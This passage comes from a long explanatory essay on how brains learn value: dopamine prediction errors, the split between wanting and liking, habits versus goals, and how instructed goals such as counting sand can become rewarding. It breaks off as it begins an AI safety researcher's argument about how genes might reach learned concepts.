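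The dopamine release behaved like an action prediction error, the gap between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. It shrank as the mice practised and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar tone with unfamiliar noise. When they artificially boosted the release as a mouse chose a side, the mouse became more likely to choose that side after hearing the same sound again. Yet mice didn't seek out a place where they received the same stimulation, so it doesn't seem to have been pleasant.

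Such a signal teaches a mouse to repeat what it already does. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it began by choosing at random and continued to do so. A learner with only reward prediction errors did master it, and one with both signals learned faster. The results in mice were consistent with reward first establishing the correct action and repetition then strengthening it. Switching off the back of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but had a growing effect once the mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65% of trials.

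### What the accounts agree on

All these accounts allow for innate rewards and let a learner attach importance to things that weren't important at birth. Jeong and colleagues write that a cue acquires meaning when an animal learns that it causes something that already has meaning, which is close to how the temporal-difference formula defines value. Even if dopamine also teaches animals how neutral events are linked, those links give an animal no reason to pursue anything until one of them leads to something it values. Action prediction errors can preserve a pattern of behaviour, but something else has to make that behaviour worth adopting. So the accounts disagree mostly about what the brain stores and when it updates it, and much less about whether learned value depends on reward.

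### Coins, praise and a song

Ruth's six-year-old daughter learns that a coin lights a button on a drinks machine, and that pressing the lit button gets her some juice. First the lit button gains value because juice follows it, and then the coin gains value because it lights the button. Putting away the dishes can then gain value if Ruth pays her for it. In the simplest version of this, which Pavlov described, an animal responds to a cue that predicts another cue. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning.

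Discounting lowers the value of links far from the reward. If each link takes one step and the discount factor is 0.9, something ten links back from the juice can reach at most about 35% of the juice's value. A person can shorten a chain by learning that one thing reliably stands for many others, which is partly why money is so useful.

Something can also gain value without a reward ever having followed it. Suppose the girl hears a jingle whenever a van turns into the street, long before she knows what the van sells. One day someone buys her an ice cream from the van while its speaker is broken. The next time she hears the jingle, she runs outside. In the laboratory version, an animal first experiences cue A followed by cue B, and later B alone followed by reward. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes how dopamine neurons then respond to A, although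 no reward has ever followed it. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons respond to such inferred value in the same way as to value learned from direct experience.

This matters a great deal for people because they learn many of these links from conversation. If Ruth tells her daughter that a gift card works like money, her daughter can value the card before ever using one.

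Praise could acquire its value the way coins do. "Well done" often comes before a hug or a treat, so a child who didn't care about the words at first could come to care about them. But praise may also be rewarding from the beginning, through social drives, and a parent can't easily tell how much each contributes. A song can gain value from its association with a person or a summer. That would explain why Ruth turns up the radio for a song she knows is bad, but it would less easily explain why she loves a song the first time she hears it.

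Montague, King-Casas and Cohen (2006) review brain imaging studies that found a consistent set of neural responses to rewards ranging from squirts of juice to preferred cultural artefacts. This suggests that learned and innate rewards share some neural mechanisms, but it doesn't show that every preference for a cultural object developed from an innate reward such as juice.

### When the reward stops

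In the temporal-difference model, a cue keeps its learned value only if the reward keeps following it. If Ruth stops buying juice, each opening of the fridge halves the value of the sound, which falls below 0.001 after ten openings. A learned value may disappear even faster when the animal knows what the cue leads to. Dudhabhate and Costa cite work showing that when a particular reward loses its appeal, the dopamine response to it drops immediately.

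But animals don't forget the connection so easily. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a preprint from the San Francisco laboratory, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. Some mice then heard A without sugar until they stopped responding to it. When the sugar returned, they relearned A within a few trials, much faster than they had first learned it. Other mice also stopped getting sugar after A but kept getting it after B. They relearned A only about as fast as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

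This makes sense if mice look back from each reward to what came before it. A mouse that gets no sugar has no reason to revise its belief about what comes before sugar, while one that keeps getting sugar without A learns that A doesn't come before it. Prediction-error theorists instead explain the fast relearning by supposing that the mouse infers it has entered a different context and keeps the old prediction for when the old context returns.

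To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave another group of mice five daily sessions of A without sugar, then sessions in which B led to sugar. If the mice had stored A away with an old context, later experience with B shouldn't have damaged the memory. But the mice were slow to relearn A, so the memory had been damaged. The result favours the explanation that mice learn by looking back from the reward, though other laboratories will need to repeat it.

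Actions can persist for months without reward. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that links between stimuli and actions in the tail of the striatum survive for more than 100 days without reinforcement. But behaviour can outlast the value that led to it, so if the girl still picks up coins from the pavement as an adult, she may or may not care about having them.

Value can also linger in the temporal-difference model. Suppose the girl keeps a coin worth $V$ in a drawer and never tries to spend it. At each step, no reward arrives and she still has the coin, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the error is 0.9$V$ − $V$, or −0.1$V$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the coin loses only 5% of its value per step, compared with 50% at each failed attempt to get juice. With no discounting, it would lose nothing. In this model, a saver who never spends may therefore go on valuing money long after it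 has stopped buying anything, though real savers surely have other reasons too.

### Which things can acquire value

The learning system puts few limits on what can become valuable. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, mice will press a lever just to have their dopamine neurons switched on, and some continue even when each press also shocks their feet. A lever doesn't resemble food or company. A person can probably come to value anything she can represent, if she can learn that it leads to something she already values.

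A child may never have the experiences that would make counting sand matter to her, though. For it to gain value by trial and error, she would have to count some sand and then get some reward. A teacher could provide the reward by praising her for every hundred grains. Left to herself on a beach, she will probably dig a hole, because digging is fun from the first minute. Blocking also limits how much value some things gain, even when a reward follows them. If her grandfather always brings sweets and she already expects them when she sees him, the hat he starts wearing to her house won't gain much value from the sweets.

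The imaginary Ruth who finds only coffee rewarding can come to value her daughter's health if her daughter makes the coffee. She might nurse the girl through a fever with real urgency. But the evidence about devalued rewards suggests that her concern could vanish the day she stopped liking coffee. If she bought a coffee machine, the girl's health would gradually stop predicting anything Ruth wanted.

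## Wanting and liking: two systems that can come apart

Halfway through her third cup of coffee, Ruth notices that she isn't enjoying it. She finishes it anyway, and an hour later the smell from the kitchen draws her back. If coffee were rewarding only because it is pleasant, a few dull cups should make the smell less attractive, and she should stop going back for more.

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson would explain this by distinguishing two brain systems. Liking is the pleasure reaction to getting something. Wanting, also called incentive salience, is the motivational pull that makes a cue or object hard to ignore and tempting to approach. They usually put "wanting" in quotation marks to separate it from ordinary desires that involve thinking about a goal, such as Ruth's desire to finish her invoices. She can sincerely desire to cut down on coffee while its smell still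 tempts her to drink it.

### Measuring each one in a rat

Researchers measure wanting by what an animal does to get something, such as pressing a lever, approaching a cue or eating a lot. Berridge and Robinson (1998) point out in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that researchers had long measured liking the same way. Measuring both the same way could not have revealed a difference between them.

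Researchers can measure liking separately from wanting by watching facial reactions to tastes. Human babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and they gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. An experimenter can send a solution through a tube into a rat's mouth, film its face and count the reactions in slow motion. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the taste, so the measure works even if the rat wants nothing.

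Morphine in the shell of the nucleus accumbens increases these liking reactions. Other work from Berridge's group found that anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical that the brain makes, has a similar effect there. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson's contrast between the small, fragile systems that produce liking and the large, robust systems that produce wanting, which include the dopamine system.

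### Rats with almost no dopamine

In the 1980s many neuroscientists, including Berridge and Robinson, thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Rats that lose most of their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, as one would expect if food no longer gave them pleasure.

To test this, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and fed them by tube. They analysed the twelve that never ate on their own during the 17 days after surgery. On average, these rats had lost 90% of the dopamine in the main part of the striatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. They still showed as many liking reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and the number rose when the sugar was stronger. Three of the twelve had lost over 99% in both regions, and they also reacted normally to sugar.

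Berridge and Robinson tested whether these faces were just reflexes that a rat could make without feeling pleasure, because a rat whose forebrain has been disconnected still makes them. They gave eight of the rats a new sweet drink and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings, the rats gaped at the drink they had first licked their lips at, just as healthy rats did. This change requires the forebrain, so the faces were more than reflexes. It also means that rats can learn a new dislike with very little dopamine, which limits how much of reward learning can depend on dopamine.

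In studies cited in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024), suppressing dopamine in people also reduced their wanting for rewards but not their liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

### Wanting more without liking more

Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine pathways among others, makes rats eat avidly. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used the rats' facial reactions to sweet tastes to test whether stimulation makes food more pleasant. They found no increase in liking reactions, and if anything the rats showed more disgust. Drugs that stimulate the dopamine system can also make rats work harder for food without increasing their liking reactions.

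The most extreme case involves a metal rod that gives mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid it after touching it once or twice. In a 2024 review, Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which researchers used light to stimulate neurons in the amygdala, a region that can activate the wanting system, whenever a rat encountered the rod. These rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge argue that the rats wanted the rod even though the shocks still hurt.

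Rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine when the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, and did the reverse when the researchers paired it with cocaine. So what the rats came to want depended on what was present during the stimulation.

### The salt experiment

A learner could have separate systems for wanting and liking and still base its wanting entirely on past rewards. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats do. (This Robinson is Mike, not Terry.)

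Researchers trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever appeared just before a salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, flowed into the rat's mouth. Another appeared before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

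After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that imitate a severe shortage of salt, a state they had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, but showed no increased interest in the other levers. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, and this time they liked it. Once their salt balance had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since.

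A learner that only stores past reward can't do this. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −1 and the learning rate is 0.5. When nothing follows the lever, the reward is 0, so the value rises to −0.5 and then to −0.25, but never becomes positive. If the rat instead tasted salt in its new state and the taste was now worth 1, the value would rise from −1 to 0 after the first taste and to 0.5 after the second. But the rats were nibbling the lever before the first taste.

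A planner that remembers how good each outcome has been would do no better, because salt had always been disgusting. Rats failed in this way in some earlier experiments. They didn't perform a learned action to get salt until they had tasted salt while deprived of it. Mike Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue makes the difference. In their account, the lever brings back the memory of a salty taste, and the brain recalculates what that taste is currently worth to the body. The homeostatic reward formula could supply the new value if the rat can apply it to a taste it only remembers.

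To describe the change in wanting, they use a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is what the animal has learned about the cue, and κ represents the present state of its brain. When that state is the same as it was during learning, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If $r_t$ is −2 and the shortage of salt raises κ to 100, the lever is worth −2 + 4.6, or 2.6, ignoring any later rewards. But κ has to be specific to salt, because a general increase would have made the third lever attractive too.

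More than 80% of the rats also made liking reactions as the salt lever was about to withdraw, so the experiment isn't a case of wanting without liking. Dopamine's contribution is also unclear. Other rats that went through the same procedure showed more activity in dopamine-related regions, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite.

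### Gambling and shopping on dopamine agonists

Many people with Parkinson's take dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients to find out how often compulsive behaviour accompanies these drugs. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they chose patients at random during scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about four kinds of behaviour. The medical news site MDedge reports these rates from a conference poster on the study:

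| Current disorder | On an agonist | Not on an agonist |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

This cross-sectional study compared patients at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the gambling began before or after the tablets. Doctors may also prescribe agonists more often to patients already at higher risk, such as younger people.

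A French study that followed 411 patients for an average of 3.3 years helps show when the disorders start and stop relative to drug use. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 260 agonist users had no such disorder at the start and that 52% of them developed one. The study used a single item on a rating scale, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, found that the disorders remained common after patients cut their dose, even by more than half. Among patients who stopped taking agonists, the odds of a disorder were no longer significantly higher than among those who had never taken one. The doctors didn't assign the drugs at random, but it seems unlikely that the behaviour came and went with the tablets for some other reason.

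These rates don't measure pleasure, and a patient who starts gambling may well enjoy it. Better evidence comes from patients who take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine. Some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. According to the 2024 review, they don't necessarily like the drug more than other patients do. In one imaging study, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released in such patients correlated with how much they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

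### Addiction

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction also involves a growing gap between wanting and liking. On their theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to drugs and drug cues, and the change can last for years. These people come to want the drug more without liking it more. Some people are more vulnerable than others, and according to the 2024 review, 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted.

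An older explanation is that people with addictions take drugs to escape withdrawal. Terry Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but people also relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until near the end, when they can soon have one. If withdrawal alone caused the craving, we would expect it to build steadily during the flight.

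The name "wanting without liking" exaggerates what usually happens. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high. An experiment with cocaine users showed a clearer separation. They could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both substances were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

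On a rival view, addiction comes from a mistaken prediction. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes the psychiatrist Steven Hyman, who calls addiction a "pathological usurpation" of the processes that normally serve reward learning. The prediction-error formula suggests one way this could happen. When Ruth's daughter fully expects juice, the juice produces no error and its value stops rising. But suppose a drug raises dopamine directly and so produces an error of 1 every time, however much the user expects. With a learning rate of 0.5, the drug's value would keep rising by 0.5 with each dose.

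The disagreement is easier to state using a distinction that Berridge and Aldridge take from Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Predicted utility is how good someone expects an outcome to be, and decision utility is how strongly the outcome drives their choice. If Ruth goes back for a fourth cup because she wrongly expects to enjoy it, her predicted utility is too high. If she expects it to be as dull as the third and goes anyway, her decision utility is higher than her predicted utility. Berridge thinks many cravings are like this second case.

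People with addictions who say they no longer expect much pleasure seem to support him. But a defender of the rival view can reply that the mistaken prediction is in the dopamine system, where they have no conscious access to it. The salt experiment is harder for the rival view to explain, because it shows that a cue's pull can change before the animal has anything new to learn from. However, the rats did like the salt when they got it, so the experiment doesn't show that addiction works this way. Both mechanisms could easily operate in the same person.

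### Pursuing what gives no pleasure

Psychological hedonists believe that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure. They can accept that people are often disappointed, because on their view people pursue what they expect to enjoy. They have more trouble explaining the cocaine users, who favoured one button while insisting that both were worthless.

A hedonist might answer that pressing a button out of an unconscious urge doesn't amount to having a goal. How convincing this is depends on what a desire is, a question philosophers test with the case of addiction. But it is less convincing for the patients who go from one neurologist to another to get extra prescriptions. That takes appointments, planning and probably some lying, all for a drug they don't necessarily like more than other patients do. Their behavior makes it hard to see how pleasure could be the only thing people pursue.

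What someone pursues can also change while their beliefs stay the same. The rats learned nothing new about the lever overnight, yet what they pursued changed. A patient learns nothing about the odds at roulette from taking a tablet either, but the tablet might make him more optimistic about them, so the rats are the clearer example.

In the patients, the drugs mostly seem to strengthen pursuits that are common among people who don't take them, such as buying, eating, sex and gambling. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, also found excessive devotion to hobbies in 14.7% of people with Parkinson's, and more often in those taking agonists than in those who had never taken them.

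The shock rod suggests that the range could be wider. In ordinary learning, a thing gains value by leading to something the animal already values, but the rod led only to pain. If the same method worked in people, an experimenter could perhaps make a woman want to count grains of sand by stimulating the right neurons whenever she picked one up.

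## Choosing: habits, plans, and goals adopted on instruction

An experimenter who wanted Ruth to count sand could ask her to do it instead of stimulating her brain. She would probably count for an hour, and she would be annoyed if someone bumped the table and made her lose her place. So the count would have come to matter to her a little, although counting sand had never led to anything she valued. Knowing how people choose between actions, including actions they perform with no goal in mind, helps explain how a request can have this effect.

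### Testing whether an action has a goal

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may be pressing to get them, or only out of habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard way to tell the difference, which the psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed. After training, experimenters make the pellets less appealing to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats some. They then return it to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so that the rat can't learn to stop by pressing and tasting a pellet. A rat that presses less from the start must know that pressing leads to pellets and take account of what they are worth to it now.

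Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. Rats with moderate training press less for the spoiled pellets, so their pressing is goal-directed. Rats with much more training keep pressing for food they no longer want, which psychologists call a habit.

The usual explanation is that two systems control action. The goal-directed system uses knowledge of what each action leads to, together with the present value of each outcome. A simple way to write its estimate for an action $a$ is

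$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, v_{\text{now}}(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $v_{\text{now}}(o)$ is the outcome's current value. If half of all presses bring a pellet and a pellet is worth 4, a press is worth 2. When the rat has had enough pellets, $v_{\text{now}}$ falls to 0, and so does the value of pressing. The habit system uses only the present situation, producing whichever response past reward and repetition have attached to that situation. It doesn't use the pellet's current value, so a drop in that value doesn't immediately change the response.

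*Neuroimaging studies of the striatum in cognition Part I* attributes a three-stage account of learning to Balleine and Dickinson. In their account, an animal first learns what an action produces, then learns what the product is worth, and only after many repetitions responds regardless of that worth. Learning the product's worth can require tasting it in the relevant state, which would explain why the rats wouldn't work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived.

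Suppose a stomach bug puts Ruth off coffee. The next morning, out of habit, she fills the kettle and measures out the coffee before she remembers. She acts as if she wants coffee even though she doesn't, so habitual behaviour is poor evidence of an agent's goals.

### Why habits are hard to produce in people

People seem to have habits. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) repeat an example of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovations. But in five attempts between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues failed to strengthen habits in healthy people by giving them more training.

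In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students had electrodes on both wrists and a pedal for each foot. A white rectangle on the left of the screen meant a shock to the left wrist was coming, and pressing the left pedal within three-quarters of a second prevented it. The right side worked the same way. One group practised with each rectangle twice and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected one wrist's electrodes in front of the student and showed the rectangles again. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist. The researchers found no evidence that students with more practice did this more than those with less.

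The other four experiments used loud noise, points or snacks, and training lasted up to three days. Two of them repeated the only earlier experiment in which extra training had produced habits in people. Participants in all five experiments made some pointless responses, particularly for snacks they had already eaten their fill of, but extra training didn't increase these responses.

De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. Three days may be too short to form one, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average, with a range of 18 to 254. The tasks may also have kept participants thinking about what they were doing, which would let them override any habit they had formed. In a field experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the habit did not have this effect in a meeting room.

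The test is also ambiguous, because someone who keeps pressing may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding more than others do, and de Wit and colleagues think weak control explains this better than strong habits. *Kicking the habit* (2018) goes further, reporting that people whose behaviour looked habitual in earlier tests of this type knew enough about the outcomes that they could have been acting on that knowledge.

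Three studies cited by De Wit and colleagues give reason to doubt that the habit system is the temporal-difference learner with its stored values. The studies compared people's learning style on another task with their response to devaluation. How much people planned with a model of the task predicted whether they adjusted to devaluation, but how much they relied on stored values didn't predict whether they kept responding for a devalued outcome.

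At least in short laboratory tasks, people's actions seem to depend mostly on which outcomes they expect and how much they value them. The goals they can pursue then depend largely on which outcomes they can value.

### Comparing a bath with a volcano

The formula needs a number for every outcome, however different the outcomes are. Ruth might have to choose between taking a hot bath and helping her daughter build a volcano for school. According to the common-currency account, her brain values both options on a single scale, and she chooses the one with the higher value. The homeostatic formula similarly combines bodily needs such as hunger and thirst into one drive.

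Some of the best-known evidence comes from monkeys. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, the two offers are worth the same to it, and a neuron that encodes value should respond equally to both. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, found such neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, report that many later studies confirmed and extended the finding. For people, *The Neuroscience of Desire*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, points to the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is near the orbitofrontal cortex. It reports that more than a dozen studies of primates, including humans, found a common scale of value in these regions.

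*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011) suggests that the circuits for valuing different rewards must converge, because people can choose between them. That doesn't strictly follow, since a monkey could make the same choices without a common scale of value, using a rule such as "take the grape unless there are more than three drops of apple". But with twenty kinds of goods, it would have to learn a separate rule for each of 190 pairs.

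A more serious problem is that participants in these experiments usually try to pick the best option, so the most valuable option is also the one that fits the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated value from fit by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. How well an option fit the task explained choices and brain activity better than reward did, although they also found separate signals of expected reward. Some activity that earlier researchers interpreted as value may therefore have reflected how well an option fit the task.

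In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) note that a compass is worth more than gold to someone who is lost. Participants in their study imagined using objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Prefrontal regions represented the same object differently depending on how useful it was for the current goal. The researchers also found a pattern that represented value whatever the goal was. This fits a common scale of value on which an object's position depends on what the person is trying to do.

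Researchers also disagree about whether each person has only one scale of value. On the morning after Ruth's stomach bug, years of good coffee might give the kettle a stored value of 5, while planning gives it −4. On one view, these are two inconsistent values and the systems compete for control, so there is no single answer to how much Ruth wants coffee. On another view, both contribute to one final value. If the stored value has a weight of 0.3 and the planned value a weight of 0.7, the total is −1.3 and she leaves the kettle alone. *The Neuroscience of Desire* judged the dispute too close to call, but leaned towards a single final value. Ruth's behaviour may not be enough to settle it, since she could leave the kettle alone on either view.

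### How a third option can change a choice

Neurons can fire only so fast, yet people choose between sandwiches one day and houses the next. One proposed solution is for the brain to rescale values to suit the options on offer. *The Neuroscience of Desire* suggests that it may do so by a form of normalization like one that researchers found in the visual cortex. In divisive normalization, the brain divides each value by a constant plus the sum of all the values on offer:

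$$\hat v_i = \frac{v_i}{\sigma + \sum_j v_j}$$

Suppose Ruth is choosing between a lemon cake worth 10 and a carrot cake worth 8, and the constant σ is 1. The values sum to 18, so the rescaled values are 10/19 and 8/19, or about 0.526 and 0.421. The gap between them is 0.105. If the café also has a fruit cake worth 6, the rescaled values of the first two cakes become 10/25 and 8/25, or 0.40 and 0.32, and the gap shrinks to 0.08.

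Dividing all the values by the same number can't change their order, so if neurons were perfectly reliable, Ruth would still always choose the lemon cake. But their firing is partly random. If the random variation in the gap between lemon and carrot has a standard deviation of 0.1, carrot will come out ahead about 15% of the time when there are two cakes and 21% when there are three. Adding the fruit cake makes her worse at choosing between the other two, even if she would rarely choose it.

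Experimenters have reported results both for and against this effect in actual choices, so the formula is not yet established. Even if the formula is right, it describes how reliably people choose what they value most and sets no limit on what they can value.

### Whether people can want objective amounts

*Do Humans Want Things*, a LessWrong essay from 2011, draws a much stronger conclusion from relative encoding. Its main example is a man in blue jeans who walks out of a windowless room into the sun. By the essay's figures, his jeans now reflect about a million times as much light, but they look the same. The eye measures light relative to the local average and discards the absolute amount before any signal reaches the brain. Other senses work similarly, which is why people soon stop noticing the clothes they put on.

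The essay argues that the brain can't directly encode value for an objective intensity if it never receives information about that intensity. It also cites evidence that some brain regions encode value itself in relative terms. It then asks in what sense people can want objective states of the world at all.

Discarding the absolute amount of light helps people see that the jeans are blue, an objective fact that stays the same indoors and out. Information that one sense discards can also reach the brain by another route. One reader replied that he could easily care whether he had $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, although his nervous system isn't wired to the bank's computers. Ruth can feel only roughly how hot her daughter's forehead is, but she can read 39.4°C on a thermometer and want it to be below 38.

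In the discussion, the essay's author settled for the narrower claim that one mechanism for valuing stimuli can't encode their objective intensity. That is plausible, and it may explain why Ruth's hand can't detect half a degree of fever. But it limits only what she can value through that mechanism.

The claim about value itself is also disputed. *The Neuroscience of Desire* reports that the brain regions that assign values encode them in absolute terms, and that only the regions that make the choice rescale them.

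The essay has better evidence in an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. When they described an option as saving 200 people, 72% of participants chose it. When they described a numerically identical option in terms of 400 deaths, only 22% did. This isn't just a harmless adjustment on a relative scale, because the wording changed what people chose while the outcome stayed the same. But it is weak evidence that people don't want to save lives, since it suggests that they do and that how strongly an option attracts them depends on how someone describes it.

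### Making an arbitrary picture rewarding

If people can value a number on a thermometer, perhaps they can value anything they are told to aim for. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* by examining whether people could learn which actions to take when the only feedback was an unfamiliar picture that counted as the goal. The study's preprint, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (2020), describes the pictures as abstract fractals that people saw only once, so they could not have learned that a particular picture led to something good.

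People learned from the pictures, which produced reward-like signals in dopamine circuits. The researchers also found evidence that parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in holding and applying instructions may shape these signals.

Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, studied the drawbacks of this ability. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks, a correct response earned "+1". In others, each trial began with two fractals, one labeled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct response produced the goal fractal.

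The 54 participants in the first experiment learned better from points than from fractals, even when the same fractal was the goal throughout a block. They did worse as the number of goal fractals in a block rose from one to four, although only one pair mattered on any trial. Molinaro and Collins think people at first hold the goal in working memory, which can store only a little information at once, and that this leaves less room for learning the keys.

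With practice, people may replace the list of goals with a simple rule. The second experiment tested this with 51 participants and eight shapes that differed in form, colour and whether they were filled in. In the easier blocks, one feature identified every goal, so the rule might be "anything filled in". In the harder blocks, participants had to consider all three features together. Both kinds of block had the same number of goals, shown equally often, but participants were more accurate in the easier blocks, by an estimated 3 to 13 percentage points. So accuracy depends on how simply the goals can be described, as well as on how many there are.

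An instruction can even reverse the meaning of a familiar reward. *When 0 is good* reports that pursuing a counterintuitive goal instead of the usual +1 reduced people's use of working memory in learning.

### Goals that set their own rewards

These results reverse the usual explanation, in which goals follow from rewards. Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* that a person's current goal also determines what counts as a reward. A runner who finishes a marathon in four hours and five minutes may be delighted if she was aiming for four and a half hours and disappointed if she was aiming for four.

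One extension of the homeostatic theory treats goals as "cognitive setpoints". Ruth's body fixes her ideal temperature, but she can choose a target of a thousand grains of sand, and each grain then brings her closer to it. The formula for hunger would need changes to work for such goals. If the drive were the squared distance from the target, the first grain would reduce it by 1,999 and the last by only 1. Yet Molinaro and Collins cite an experiment in which mice ran faster as they approached food at the end of a corridor. Ruth would probably also care more about grain 999 than about grain 2.

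*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) offers a different account of how goals affect value. It distinguishes selecting a goal, when people weigh costs and benefits carefully, from pursuing one, when progress towards the goal dominates everything else. This would explain why Ruth might hesitate before agreeing to count sand but be reluctant to stop at 950. It also fits an experiment that Molinaro and Collins describe in their 2023 review. People chose one of two equally distant targets on a grid and set off. They typically kept going towards the target they had chosen, even when a disruption moved them closer to the other one.

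People don't need an experimenter to give them goals of this kind. In another study from the same review, children fetched objects efficiently when researchers asked for them, but added steps, such as following patterns on the floor, when the task was a game. People also pick up goals by watching what others pursue. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues propose in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* that people choose some goals because they are getting better at them.

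### How far an instruction can reach

The content of a goal seems to matter very little. The fractals weren't food, company or money, but people still learned from them. A person needs a way to recognise success, preferably by a simple rule. Counting sand meets this condition easily, unlike being a good parent, where no single feature distinguishes a good evening with a child from a bad one. A parent who wants clear feedback may end up aiming for good school reports instead.

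But an instructed goal may not be a final goal. The participants presumably pursued fractals because they had agreed to take part and wanted to do well. Molinaro and Collins (2026) treat goal-dependent outcomes as a third class of reward, whose value comes from current objectives and not from past association with food or money. One could also compare the label "Goal" to Ruth telling her daughter that a gift card works like money. Participants learn from the label that the fractal means success, and they may already value success or the experimenter's approval. The learning results fit either interpretation, because in both cases the fractal becomes rewarding without any history of reward.

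The experimenter could test whether Ruth had come to want a count of the sand for its own sake by devaluing his own approval. He could tell her that the study was over, that he had lost the data and that nobody would ever look at her total. If she then went home, the count had been a means to helping him. If she kept counting on the beach until dark, it would be harder to identify another goal she was pursuing.

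People also have to choose which goals to adopt, and in their 2023 review Molinaro and Collins treat this as another choice based on value. They admit that this can make the theory somewhat circular, because people choose goals based on the value of outcomes, which itself depends on their goals. Part of the answer is that some goals derive their value from innate set points. For example, a student may want to become a doctor partly for the salary, and want the salary for the comforts it buys. This explanation doesn't cover a student who wants to be a doctor because she can't bear to see people suffer.

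## How simple rewards give rise to abstract and moral goals

The student who can't bear to see people suffer cares about something that no sense organ detects. If inborn detectors are as crude as Byrnes thinks, genes can't attach motivation directly to learned concepts such as suffering, justice, status and death. Yet most people fear death, want others to think well of them and care at least somewhat about fairness.

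### Why genes can't easily reach a learned concept

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner set out this problem in a 2022 essay on his website, TurnTrout. His main example is the fear of death, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

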